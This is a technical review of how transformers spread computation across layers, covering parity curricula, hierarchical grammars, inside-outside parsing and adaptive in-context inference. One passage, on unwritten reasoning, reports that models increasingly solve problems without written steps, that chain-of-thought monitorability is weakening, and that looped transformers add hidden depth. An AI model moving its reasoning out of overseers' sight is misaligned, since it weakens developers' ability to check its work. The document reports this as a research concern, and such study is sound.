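The task is again parity, the product of a hidden subset of input bits written as 1 or −1. A shallow circuit can compute it by counting the −1s in the subset and checking whether the count is odd, so the difficulty is finding the subset, not depth. If the input has 30 bits and the subset has 8, there are 5,852,925 possibilities, and a model that has identified seven of the eight bits still predicts no better than chance. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Kim and Suzuki that small errors in the gradients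 are enough to make any gradient-based method fail if it sees only inputs and answers and uses polynomially many examples and steps.

Huang and colleagues create intermediate steps by multiplying the hidden bits in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. Eight hidden bits give a binary tree with seven internal nodes on three levels. If the hidden bits are −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1 and 1, the values are as follows.

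| Level | What each node contains | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product of two hidden bits | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| 2 | Product of four hidden bits | −1, −1 |
| 3 | Product of all eight | 1 |

A model that writes its steps has to write these seven values (*k* − 1 for *k* hidden bits) one after another. A curriculum like Deng's, which removes one value at a time, takes seven stages. Huang and colleagues remove a whole level at a time, so they need only log₂ *k* stages, or three for eight bits. Each stage trains one more layer.

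| Stage | Values still in the training sequences | Values replaced by zeros | What the new layer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | The four products of two bits |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | The two products of four bits |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | The final product |

In the second stage, the pair products are no longer in the input, so the second layer has to get them from the first layer's output. In the third stage, the last layer depends on both earlier layers. At test time all seven positions contain zeros, and the network produces the answer in one pass.

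Within a layer, the calculation is simple. The position for each node puts half of its attention on each of the node's two children, so it receives the average of their values. That average is 1 or −1 if the children are equal and 0 if they differ. A fixed function φ then turns it into their product:

φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1,  φ(0) = −1

In the experiments, φ(t) = −cos(πt).

Training has to find each node's two children. At the start, attention is uniform, so a node on the first level receives the average of all the input bits. Close to zero, φ behaves like a constant plus a multiple of the squared average. The square contains every product of two different bits, and with 30 bits each product has a coefficient of 2/30², or about 0.002. Only one product always equals the node's correct value, so the gradient favours the two bits in that product. The full subset is much harder to find than a pair,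 because the product of all eight hidden bits first appears in the eighth power of the average, where its coefficient is 8!/30⁸, or about 0.00000006.

### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer with log₂ *k* layers learns the task with a single gradient step at each stage. The size of the subset must be a power of 2 and grow in proportion to the number of input bits *n*. Each stage needs a fresh batch of at least the order of n^(2+ε) examples, where ε is any positive constant. With high probability, the error on the test inputs is then at most

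exp(−C · n^(ε/16))

for some positive constant *C*. The total number of examples is polynomial in *n*, as it is for a model that writes its steps.

The theorem holds for sufficiently large *n*, which is a real restriction because the exponent is small. If ε is 1, n^(ε/16) is only about 1.5 for a 1,000-bit input. The result is best read as a proof that the curriculum removes the obstacle in principle.

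The network also needs several aids that an ordinary transformer doesn't have:

- A restricted attention mask lets the position for each node attend only to lower levels of the tree. The usual mask would let it attend to every earlier position, including other nodes on its own level.
- Gated connections replace the usual additions to the residual stream. Each layer can update only the positions on one level of the tree, while the other positions pass on what they had. Without the gates, untrained layers would average many random bits and give nearly every position the value φ(0) = −1, and the resulting noise would drown out the gradient that identifies the right pair.
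- The fixed function φ takes the place of a trained feedforward block, so the network doesn't have to learn how to multiply two bits.
- After each gradient step, the algorithm rounds the attention weights to whole numbers. This stops small errors from building up and keeps the layers from earlier stages unchanged.

The positions filled with zeros help too, because they give the network somewhere to store the intermediate products.

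The gates matter most for the layer-by-layer claim, because Huang and colleagues set them by hand from the shape of the tree. This fixes which layer handles which level before training starts. The model then learns which positions each node should combine. The theorem shows that, given this assignment, layers can learn to build on each other's results in sequence, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary transformer to divide the work the same way.

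Huang and colleagues also trained a four-layer network of this kind on inputs of 30 bits with 16 of them hidden, which gives a tree with 15 internal nodes and four levels. The loss jumped at the start of each new stage, when another level disappeared from the input, and quickly fell back to nearly zero. After 2,000 training steps in total, the network answered every validation example correctly, and each layer attended almost entirely to the two children of each node on its level. This is clear evidence that the curriculum works with a realistic input size and a standard training method, but the network still had the mask, the gates and the fixed function.

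None of this is in-context learning, because the hidden subset stays the same throughout training and the network stores it in its attention weights. Each prompt contains one string of bits and no examples, so a network trained on one subset could not switch to another without further training. GPT-4o, by contrast, had to find the relevant bits of a parity function using only the 100 examples in its prompt. The parity tree is evidence for layered composition, in which later layers combine the results of earlier ones, but it doesn't show whether language models handle two-step tasks from their prompts this way.

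### The same task in one layer

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove that a single layer can absorb the written steps of a parity task too. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. The written steps are running parities, where the first covers one bit of the subset, the second covers two, and so on up to the whole subset.

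In the first phase of training, the network learns to write all of these values. Each one depends only on the previous value and one new bit. The researchers then remove the written values one at a time, starting with the earliest. Once the first is removed, the network must produce the second directly from the input. It can already find the first hidden bit, so it only has to add one more. By the last phase, the attention head adds up all the hidden bits, and a fixed function outputs 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd.

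If −1 is written as 1 and 1 as 0, the eight bits from the earlier example sum to 4 and the answer is 0, which corresponds to a product of 1, as before. The network needs one layer, while Huang's needs three.

The difference comes from the fixed functions. Huang's φ can combine only two bits at a time, so eight bits take three rounds. The function that Tsilivis and colleagues use can tell whether a sum of any size is odd or even, so one round is enough. They also use linear attention, which can add up values without dividing by their number. The number of layers therefore depends on what each layer can do as well as on the structure of the task, and a task naturally described as a tree doesn't need one layer for each level.

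The one-layer theorem also relies on simplifications. Besides the fixed function, it assumes that attention depends only on position and that training changes only the attention weights. For inputs of *d* bits, each phase needs on the order of d³ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and a number of gradient steps proportional to *d*. The procedure rounds the weights to whole numbers after each phase, but experiments succeeded without rounding. Unlike Huang's bound, the guarantee is exact, so the final network gives the right answer for every possible input.

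### Where trained transformers put the steps

Both theorems fix the parts that combine the bits, but Tsilivis and colleagues also trained more ordinary transformers, whose feedforward blocks had to learn this operation. The main task was the counter that adds numbers modulo some *n* over 15 to 25 steps, and the written steps were its intermediate values.

Four-layer transformers failed when they were trained only on inputs and final answers, but succeeded when they wrote the intermediate values. When the researchers gradually removed those values, many of the models could answer directly, although four layers are too few to give each of the 25 steps its own. Some runs succeeded with only one layer. There were far more possible inputs than training sequences, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

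The researchers then varied the network's depth and width while keeping the number of weights about the same. For the counter modulo 7 over 25 steps, wider networks absorbed the steps more often than deeper ones. Networks with 25 layers, which had room for one step per layer, did poorly. Tsilivis and colleagues take this as evidence that the steps spread across the network's width rather than along its depth. The evidence is indirect, because very deep networks can be harder to train for other reasons, and success rates don't show what each layer computes. Probes or patching would test the idea more directly. But the results count against the assumption that a model trained on a sequence of steps must have kept that sequence.

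The difficulty also depended on the modulus. Counters modulo 11 or 13 were harder to absorb than counters modulo 14, 15 or 16, although they have fewer states. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a network can split some counters into smaller ones. To add 7 and 11 modulo 15, for instance, it can work modulo 3, where the sum is 0, and modulo 5, where it is 3. The only number below 15 with those remainders is 3, so the answer is 3. They prove that the width a network needs for this method grows with the sum of the smaller moduli, here 3 + 5 = 8. Primes such as 11 and 13 can't be split this way, but neither can 16, which is a power of a single prime, so the explanation is incomplete.

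The researchers tested the models on inputs whose totals tended to be higher or lower than in training. Models that wrote their steps did almost as well as before, but models that answered directly were much less reliable, and they got worse as more steps disappeared from the training data. This is probably because a model that writes each value only has to learn how to add two numbers, while one that answers directly has to combine many numbers at once and may learn a method that works only for typical totals. Extra layers made direct answers more reliable for the counter modulo 2 but not for those modulo 3 or 5.

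A gradual curriculum may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers on a mixture of sequences with chains of every length, from no steps to all of them, with a hint about the answer's length. A single model could then answer directly or write out all the steps, depending on the hint. When it wrote the steps, it could recover much of its reliability on unusual inputs. Ordinary text also contains both long and short explanations of similar problems, so language models may learn to do some steps internally without special training.

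### Unwritten reasoning in current models

Large language models are getting better at solving problems without written steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), found that this ability improves as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the network after its initial training on text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts that text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026) on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to solve problems without written steps.

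Models can get better at prediction without more layers, so some of the improvement may come from using the existing layers more efficiently, for instance by doing more of a calculation in parallel. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether this happens. The trend also matters for safety because developers rely partly on written reasoning to check what a model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

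Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes to the architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Running the same layers more than once in each pass directly raises the limit on depth. A 48-layer network that runs its layers twice performs 96 successive layer computations but stores the weights for only 48 layers. Engineers call this a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, but said that the depth of the model's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Hashim points out, the model probably still has to write down much of its reasoning.

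## Do transformers infer hidden structure one level per layer?

In the parity tree, Huang and colleagues assigned each level of the tree to a layer by hand. Other researchers have trained ordinary transformers on tree-structured data without this assignment and looked at which layers resolve which levels. When every sequence's tree has the same shape, the networks tend to resolve about one level per layer, although fewer layers are sometimes enough. When the shape varies, the most abstract symbols become readable around the middle of the network, and the later layers refine the prediction.

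### Inferring a hidden tree exactly

These studies generate their data with context-free grammars. The rules of such a grammar expand each hidden symbol into a short string of further symbols (*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, 2025). Repeated expansion produces a tree, and the model sees only the leaves. Garnier-Brun and colleagues use trees of a fixed shape, in which a given pair of symbols can have only one parent. A complete sequence therefore determines its whole tree.

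A grammar with two symbols and four leaves shows how to work backwards from the leaves. The root is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A produces AA or BB, and B produces AB or BA, with equal probability in each case. (If A stands for 1 and B for −1, each parent is the product of its children, as in the parity tree.)

In the sequence A A B A, the first pair's parent must be A and the second pair's parent must be B, so the root is B.

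If a leaf is missing, the exact method is belief propagation, which passes probabilities along the branches of the tree. On the way up, each parent combines what its two children report:

up(a) ∝ Σ M(a → bc) · up_left(b) · up_right(c)

Here M(a → bc) is the probability that *a* produces the pair *bc*, and the sum runs over all pairs. On the way down, a right-hand child receives what its parent and its left-hand sibling imply about it:

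down_right(c) ∝ Σ M(a → bc) · down(a) · up_left(b)

This sum runs over *a* and *b*, and a left-hand child gets the mirror image.

Suppose the sequence is A A B ?, with the last leaf missing. The upward pass shows that the left parent is A. The right parent is A if the last pair is BB and B if it is BA. In the downward pass, a root of A implies that the right parent is A, and a root of B implies that it is B. The right parent is therefore A with probability 0.8, and the missing leaf is B with the same probability. If the second leaf were B instead, the left parent would be B, and the best guess for the missing leaf would be A. The second leaf influences the fourth only through the root, so a model that used only nearby symbols would not capture this dependence.

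### Four layers on a four-level tree

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformer encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. The networks had four layers with one attention head each, and the trees had four levels, 16 leaves and four possible symbols. Some networks had to predict the root, and others to fill in one masked leaf.

With enough training data, the networks came close to matching both the accuracy of belief propagation and the probabilities it gives. Training on the masked task showed them only the correct symbol, so they had to infer the probabilities. On sequences of uniformly random symbols, which were very unlike the training data, their predictions had more scatter but still correlated strongly with the exact probabilities.

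To find out which correlations the networks use, the researchers also generated truncated data. They chose a level of the tree, drew each symbol there independently using its usual probabilities given the root, and then generated everything below it with the ordinary rules. Truncating just below the root produces two blocks of eight leaves, with strong correlations within each block. Truncating further down produces blocks of four, then two, then single leaves that are related only through the root.

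Networks trained to predict the root from truncated data were less accurate on full data than they could have been. Their accuracy matched that of belief propagation run on the false assumption that the data were truncated. This shared loss of accuracy is better evidence that the networks implement belief propagation than high accuracy alone would be.

The truncated data also showed that, in the masked task, the networks learned the correlations between neighbours first and then those over longer and longer distances. But the order in which a network learns the levels doesn't determine which layers handle them.

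In networks trained on full data for the masked task, attention covered wider blocks in each successive layer, which is consistent with combining pairs, then groups of four, and so on. In networks trained on data whose leaves were related only through the root, attention was nearly uniform. At each layer, a probe could accurately predict a leaf's ancestors up to the level that matched the layer, but it was less accurate for higher ancestors.

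The probes were small networks, so they might have computed some of the ancestors themselves. To check, Garnier-Brun and colleagues applied probes to the last layer of networks trained on truncated data. Even when the test sequences came from full trees, the probes could recover ancestors only up to the truncation level, so they evidently depended on information the transformer had already combined.

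Belief propagation takes four steps up the tree and four down, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that a network can manage with four layers by keeping a table of possibilities at each position, which makes the downward pass unnecessary. In the sequence A A B ?, the first layer can record at the missing leaf that the leaf is B if its parent is A, and A if its parent is B. The second layer uses the left parent, which is A, to rewrite the table in terms of the root, so that the leaf is B if the root is A, and A if the root is B. The root's probabilities then give the answer. For their grammar, this construction needs 28 numbers per position, and the trained networks had 128. The researchers don't claim that the trained networks use exactly this method.

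Networks also don't strictly need one layer per level. Those with three layers predicted the root about as well as those with four, and only one-layer networks needed much more data. In that task, the final readout receives all 16 positions at once, so it can do some of the combining. A single layer may also do more than one step, as in the one-layer parity network of Tsilivis and colleagues. Matching the number of layers to the number of levels seems to make the solution easier to interpret, and the networks may be organised differently when the numbers don't match. The study did not use ablation or patching, so the evidence that later layers use the ancestors represented in earlier ones is indirect.

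### The same question in causal models

Language models are usually causal, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer causal transformer on the random hierarchy model, a family of grammars that combines a fixed tree with randomly chosen rules. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), that combination makes it possible to calculate how much data a network needs to learn the rules. The rules differ from level to level, and all expansions of a symbol are equally likely. Cagnetta and Acevedo used five levels, 32 possible symbols and sequences of 32 tokens.

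They fitted the activations at each layer as a sum of contributions from every node in the tree. In a causal model, a parent can only become readable at the end of its block, once all its leaves have appeared. Consistent with this, even-numbered positions in the first layer represented the parent of the pair that had just ended. In the second layer, the fourth position in each block of four represented a grandparent, and the third also represented the parent of the block's first pair. The third layer represented symbols that cover eight tokens, as expected, but it also partly represented the next level up. Layers therefore matched levels closely in the first two layers and more loosely in the third and fourth.

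Cagnetta and Acevedo then averaged the dot product of the activations at two positions, a measure of similarity that also works on real text, where nobody knows the true tree. If a layer represents a symbol that covers eight tokens, its activations should stay similar over that distance. In the random hierarchy model, the similarity fell in steps where the relevant blocks ended, and the hidden symbols accounted for 55–95% of this similarity in the fourth layer.

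In five language models with 160 million to 9 billion weights, the similarity also lasted longer in later layers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks meant to separate activations into interpretable features. Features tended to stay active for more consecutive tokens in later layers, although the duration levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the network. Shuffling the positions removed most of the increase, so it didn't come only from later features being active more often. The result supports the idea that later layers represent properties of the text that change more slowly, but it can't show that each layer resolves one level of a tree.

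### When the shape of the tree varies

Sentences differ in their tree structure, and a reader often has to work out which words belong together. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this harder problem with models the size of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Their grammars had seven levels, and each hidden symbol produced two or three others, so strings could be up to 729 tokens long. The same short run of symbols could often be grouped in several ways.

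The models learned to complete the strings almost perfectly for most of the grammars. For the hardest grammar, linear probes on the last layer of the standard model recovered hidden symbols with 86–100% accuracy, depending on the level, compared with 45–71% for an untrained network. A probe could read a hidden symbol from the activations at or right next to the end of its constituent (the stretch of tokens that the symbol produces). After the researchers subtracted the effect of distance, attention was also stronger between the ends of adjacent constituents. A parser needs such connections to combine those constituents into a larger one.

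Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models use something like dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and combining the answers to smaller ones. But they say that identifying the exact procedure is nearly impossible, because a parser can combine the constituents in exponentially many orders. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (2026) also reports that causal transformers trained on grammars contain the information that parsing algorithms use, and that this information emerges progressively across the layers.

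The standard algorithm for a known grammar with trees of varying shape is called inside-outside, and belief propagation on a fixed tree is a simpler version of it. The inside pass considers every span of tokens and calculates how likely each hidden symbol would be to produce it. For rules that produce pairs, the calculation is

inside(i, n, z) = Σ R(z → ab) · inside(i, m, a) · inside(i + m, n − m, b)

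where *i* is the start of the span, *n* its length and R(z → ab) the probability of the rule. The sum runs over the symbols *a* and *b* and over every place *m* where the span could split. Some spans will look like constituents even though they don't fit the rest of the sentence. The outside pass works from the root downwards, using the context around each span to rule these out and predict any missing token.

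In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained causal transformers to predict the last token of sentences from a three-level grammar. Each hidden symbol in the grammar was equally likely to produce two symbols or three, which allows 1,872 tree shapes. In every test sentence, each hidden symbol produced three others, giving 27 tokens. About one training sentence in 8,000 had this shape.

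Suppose a sentence ends in *abc*. All three symbols may have the same parent, or *c* may belong to a pair *bc*. If the model knows that the three belong together but uses no wider context, its loss is about ln(vf), where *v* is the number of symbols and *f* the fraction of possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. If it can't tell which grouping is right, the loss rises to about

ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2

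With Parley's values of 8 and 1/4, this is the difference between choosing from about 2 equally likely symbols and from about 3.4. Early in training, the models' loss matched the higher value. It then fell towards the lower one at about the time a probe could read the parent of the preceding triple. A model that recognises that triple as a constituent can work out where the last triple starts.

For comparison, Parley trained a three-layer network only on sentences with the fixed shape. After the first layer, a linear probe predicted the last token as well as the best method that used only the lowest level of rules. After the second layer, it did as well as the best method that used two levels, and after the third, its predictions were the best possible.

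In networks trained on varying shapes, by contrast, the highest hidden symbol that Parley probed became readable around the middle layer, whether the network had six layers or 12. The prediction of the last token kept improving through the second half of the layers, which fits an inside pass followed by an outside pass. The same three-level grammar took about three layers of the smaller network and six of the larger one, so the number of levels doesn't determine how many layers the inside pass takes.

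Three-layer networks never reached the best possible loss on varying shapes, even with wider vectors, different training settings and about ten million training steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. Six layers made training better and more stable, and 12 brought almost no further gain. The table method that makes a downward pass unnecessary on a fixed tree would be harder to use on varying shapes, because the network would have to track many possible spans.

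The evidence for the downward part is weaker than for the upward part. We would expect predictions to improve towards the output of almost any network, and they also improved in Parley's fixed-shape network. However, the abstract symbol becomes readable well before the prediction is finished, which suggests two phases. Parley used only probes, so a useful next test would be to patch a different symbol into the middle layer. If the later layers carry out an outside pass, the predicted token should change to one that fits the new symbol.

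A theoretical result from the same year also works upwards and then downwards. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that *d* transformer layers, followed by 5*d* + 7 layers without attention, can model any grammar of depth *d* in which all the rules for a given symbol have the same length. For a grammar of depth 3, three transformer layers and 22 layers without attention are therefore enough. The transformer layers combine symbols upwards, one level at a time. The layers without attention then work downwards from the unfinished constituents to the set of words that can come next.

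An earlier construction for inside-outside used a number of layers proportional to the length of the sentence, which can grow exponentially with the depth of the grammar. The new construction uses fewer layers but needs one attention head per layer for every possible tree shape. A grammar with as many shapes as Parley's would need 1,872 heads in each layer. The attention patterns depend only on position and are fixed by hand. The theorem guarantees only that the model avoids impossible words, not that it gives the possible ones the right probabilities. It proves that an upward pass with one level per layer is possible, but does not show whether training would find it.

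### Does a single layer do most of the work?

Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, concludes instead that causal transformers concentrate the work of combining symbols in the first layer, and masked transformers in the last. Liu trained both kinds on the random hierarchy model and scored each layer's specialisation by how much its attention varies with the tokens' places in the tree.

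| Layer | Known rules in new combinations | Known rules with different symbol frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, causal model | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Second layer, causal model | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Last layer, masked model | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Liu's own scores support this for the masked model, but in only one of the two conditions for the causal model. When known rules appeared in new combinations, the second layer scored twice as high as the first.

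A more serious problem is that variation in attention doesn't measure how much work a layer does. In the construction by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, every layer is needed, but each position spreads its attention over twice as many others as in the layer before. Liu gives no formula for the score, only a description, but if it is the ordinary variance of attention across the 16 positions, it can fall with each layer.

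| Layer of the construction | Positions attended to | Attention on each | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.004 |

By this measure, the first layer looks about 15 times as specialised as the last, although the network would fail without either. A network that divided the work evenly could therefore appear to concentrate it in the first layer. This means we can't use the score to locate where the combining happens, though it doesn't explain why the last layer scores high in masked models. The score also leaves out the feedforward blocks, which in that construction turn a pair of children into a parent.

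Liu also infers from the two scores of 0.51 that the causal and masked models performed comparably, but a layer can attend very selectively even in a model that gives wrong answers. The average score rose early in training and then changed little, though in causal models it fell slightly as they began to generalise to new combinations. Liu interprets this fall as the work moving into fewer layers, but acknowledges that the results are correlations and that establishing causes would require interventions.

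The probing studies are better evidence about the order of the levels because they measure which hidden symbols each layer represents. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's causal model, the higher symbols became readable only after the first layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first layer does most of the combining. A direct test of Liu's claim would be to remove each layer's attention in turn and check which levels of the tree the model can no longer use.

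### The grammar is in the weights

In the studies of fixed grammars, the weights store the rules, and the network infers only the hidden tree from the prompt. It doesn't learn a new task, just as someone who parses an English sentence doesn't learn English grammar from it.

The networks that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained on truncated data illustrate the difference. Given sequences from full trees, they still predicted as if the data were truncated. They could hardly do otherwise, because a single sequence of 16 symbols provides very little information about the rules that generated it. Liu's prompts contained several example sequences, and performance improved with more of them, but the models had already been trained on those rules.

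Learning a new grammar from a prompt is harder. The network would have to infer which strings each hidden symbol can produce without seeing those symbols, and then use the rules to parse the query. It might infer the rules level by level, because the higher rules only become visible once it has grouped the leaves. But it might also estimate them all together, or recognise a grammar it had seen before. We can't tell from the results for fixed grammars which of these it would do.

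*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) comes closer to this problem, describing a transformer trained on sequences from many random grammars of two types, one simpler than the other. Each prompt joins together strings from one grammar, providing repeated evidence about its rules. The model's predictions were close to the true probabilities for the simple grammars, and for the complex ones they were closer to the complex grammar than to the simple one. This suggests that the model inferred both the type of grammar and its probabilities from the prompt. But the comparison covers only the model's outputs, so it doesn't show which layers infer the rules and which infer the tree.

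## Does a transformer narrow down the task from coarse to fine across its layers?

In the theory of Raj and Reddy (2026, also titled *Adaptive inference and function vectors in deep transformers*), a transformer has to infer the task as well as the hidden structure of a single sequence, and what each layer infers about the task determines what the next layer extracts from the examples.

### One round of measurement per layer

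The prompt contains *N* examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), all generated by the same latent variable θ, and a query. The network keeps a running summary Φ, which is empty at first. Layer ℓ + 1 does three things:

1. **Encode.** At each example, the network computes *d* numbers, λ(xᵢ, yᵢ, Φₗ), which depend on the example and on the summary so far.
2. **Pool.** Attention averages these numbers over all the examples, which gives φ = (1/N) Σ λ(xᵢ, yᵢ, Φₗ).
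3. **Append.** The network adds φ to the end of the summary, so that Φₗ₊₁ = (Φₗ, φ).

After the last layer, the query reads the summary, and a feedforward decoder combines the two into a prediction. The examples cannot attend to the query, so the summary has to work for any query, which makes it a function vector.

With a single layer, the procedure is the encode, pool and decode circuit that Gibson, Reddy and colleagues found in a network that had memorised Markov chains. A deeper network adds feedback, in which the feedforward blocks use the earlier averages to determine what each example contributes next.

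A deeper network could do better just because it gathers more information, so Raj and Reddy fix the communication budget, M = d × L, which is how many pooled numbers the network collects over all *L* layers. They then compare collecting *M* numbers at once with collecting them one after another.

### Working out the best plan backwards

Dynamic programming, working back from the last layer to the first, gives the best possible plan. Let V(Φ) be the loss that the network should expect if it has the summary Φ and makes the best use of its remaining layers. After the last layer there is nothing left to choose, so V_L(Φ_L) is the expected loss of the best prediction from Φ_L. For every earlier layer,

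Vₗ(Φₗ) = min over λ of E[ Vₗ₊₁(Φₗ, φ) ]

The network selects the encoding λ with the lowest expected final loss, averaged over the values of φ that the encoding might produce. This can differ from the encoding that reduces the loss most immediately, because some measurements are useful mainly for helping determine what to measure next. The expectation depends on Φₗ, so the best encoding generally does too.

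The same number means different things under different encodings, but the network doesn't need to store which encodings it used. Each encoding follows from the summary before it, so the earlier entries determine how to interpret the later ones.

This equation describes the policy that ideal training would leave in the weights. A transformer would not solve it while reading a prompt. The equation is usually too hard to solve exactly, so Raj and Reddy turn to linear regression, where they can work out a lot by hand.

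### Why depth doesn't help with a Gaussian prior

In the regression task, each output is θ · x plus noise, and the *K* entries of *x* are independent with variance 1. The average of yᵢxᵢ over many examples is then close to θ. If the encoding is λ = y W x, where *W* is a matrix with *d* rows, the pooled numbers are

φ = W(θ + ξ)

Each row of *W* gives a direction in which to measure θ. The error ξ has variance τ² in every direction. Because every layer uses the same examples, ξ is the same in every layer, and measuring a direction a second time adds no information.

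Suppose the prior over θ is Gaussian. Take one entry of θ with variance 4, and let τ² be 1. After a measurement, the variance that remains is 4 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8. It is 0.8 whether the reading was 3 or −3, although the best guess differs between the two cases. The general formula has the same property:

C_after = C − C Aᵀ [A (C + τ²I) Aᵀ]⁻¹ A C

Here *C* is the covariance of θ before any measurement, and the rows of *A* are the directions measured. The formula doesn't include the measured values, so the uncertainty in every direction at every stage can be computed in advance, and no measured value could change which directions to measure. One layer that measures the *M* directions of largest variance therefore does as well as *M* layers that measure one direction each.

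Bordelon and colleagues found that depth can help even with unlimited examples, but their finding applies when the distribution of the inputs changes between prompts. Raj and Reddy keep that distribution fixed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Three measurements on a small tree

To make the best later measurement depend on an early reading, Raj and Reddy build a prior from a binary tree. Every leaf is a possible task, and every branching point, or node, is one coordinate of θ. To generate a prompt, they pick a leaf at random and set

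θ = κ Σ α^(m/2) sₘ₊₁ e(s₁…sₘ), with m running from 0 to h − 1

The tree branches *h* times, and each sₘ is +1 or −1 according to the branch taken. The vector e(s₁…sₘ) has a 1 at the node reached after *m* branches and zeros elsewhere. The constant α is between 0 and 1, so the entries of θ shrink further down the tree, and κ scales θ to length 1. θ is zero at every node off the path, and the sign of its entry at a node on the path shows which branch comes next.

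A tree that branches three times has seven nodes and eight leaves. With α = 0.5, the entries along any path have sizes 0.76, 0.53 and 0.38. Suppose the task is the leaf + − +, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A three-layer network that measures one node per layer could proceed like this:

| Layer | Node measured | True entry | Noisy reading | What the sign shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
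| 1 | Root | 0.76 | 0.71 | Go to node + |
| 2 | + | −0.53 | −0.60 | Go to node + − |
| 3 | + − | 0.38 | 0.45 | The leaf is + − + |

A network whose three nodes are fixed beforehand might read the root and the two nodes below it, which have the largest variances. For this leaf, the reading at node − contains only noise, so the network learns the first two branches but not the third, leaving a seventh of θ's squared length unknown.

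A better fixed plan, however, is to measure all the nodes at a level together, by adding their entries and dividing by the square root of the number of nodes. Only one of those entries is nonzero, so the sum has the same sign as that entry. Without noise, three such measurements identify the leaf, and a single layer can make all three at once. A tree of tasks therefore makes depth useful in this model only when noise also matters.

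### How noise limits the two plans

Summing over a level adds noise from every node but signal from only one. Dividing the sum to keep the noise at τ leaves a signal of κ(α/2)^(m/2) at level *m*, where the root is level 0. A network that has already found the path can measure only the relevant node, where the signal is κα^(m/2).

Raj and Reddy use a tree that branches eight times, with 255 nodes and 256 leaves, and set α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. The scaling constant is

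κ = √[(1 − α)/(1 − α^h)] = √(0.5/0.996) ≈ 0.708

| Level | Signal with fixed level sums | Signal at the right node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.089 |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.063 |

Setting each signal equal to τ gives the level at which noise takes over:

fixed: m = 2 log(τ/κ) / log(α/2) ≈ 2.8

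adaptive: m = 2 log(τ/κ) / log α ≈ 5.6

For α = 0.5, α/2 equals α², so the adaptive cutoff is exactly twice the fixed one. The difference grows when fine details matter almost as much as coarse ones. If α were 0.9, fixed sums would reach only about level 3.6, while the signal at the right node would stay above the noise at every level.

These cutoffs are not sharp. Where the signal equals the noise, a reading still has the right sign about 84% of the time. Under the adaptive plan, a network that takes a wrong branch reads only noise from then on. Raj and Reddy describe the plan as a heuristic and don't claim that it solves the dynamic-programming equation.

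Up to the cutoffs, the loss under both plans shrinks roughly as α^M, so each extra measurement roughly halves it here. The plans should perform alike with one or two measurements and differ from about the third. Measuring single nodes in order of variance is much less efficient than either plan. Because the number of nodes doubles at each level, *M* measurements reach only about level log₂ *M*, and eight measurements cover the top three levels.

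All of this depends on each layer being able to pool only a few numbers, which is enough for the adaptive plan. If one layer could pool 255 numbers, it could measure every node at once, and a good enough decoder would do at least as well as any sequence of eight measurements.

### Three trained transformers

Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of linear-attention transformer with the same communication budget.

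| Model | Layers | Numbers pooled per layer | Feedforward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | M | 1 | Yes |
| One layer with feedforward blocks | 1 | M | Yes |
| One layer, attention only | 1 | M | No |

They built the deep network to match the theory closely. Each head passes on a single number. The residual stream carries the examples unchanged and keeps the summary in a separate space. In every layer, a feedforward block reads the summary and outputs the matrix that produces the keys, and this matrix determines the direction in which attention measures θ. A layer can therefore influence later ones only through the summary. This rules out von Oswald's form of gradient descent, in which each layer rewrites the outputs stored in the example tokens.

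With a Gaussian prior, all three models reached about the same loss, as predicted. Each prompt in this experiment contained 4,096 examples, because with fewer, random variation in the inputs would have limited how low the loss could go.

On the tree prior, with 512 examples per prompt, the three models came apart. The attention-only model matched the predicted loss for measuring the directions of largest variance. That prediction is

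loss = Σ over all i of vᵢ − Σ over the top M of vᵢ²/(vᵢ + τ²)

where the vᵢ are the variances of the coordinates. With eight measurements it comes to about 0.18, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1.

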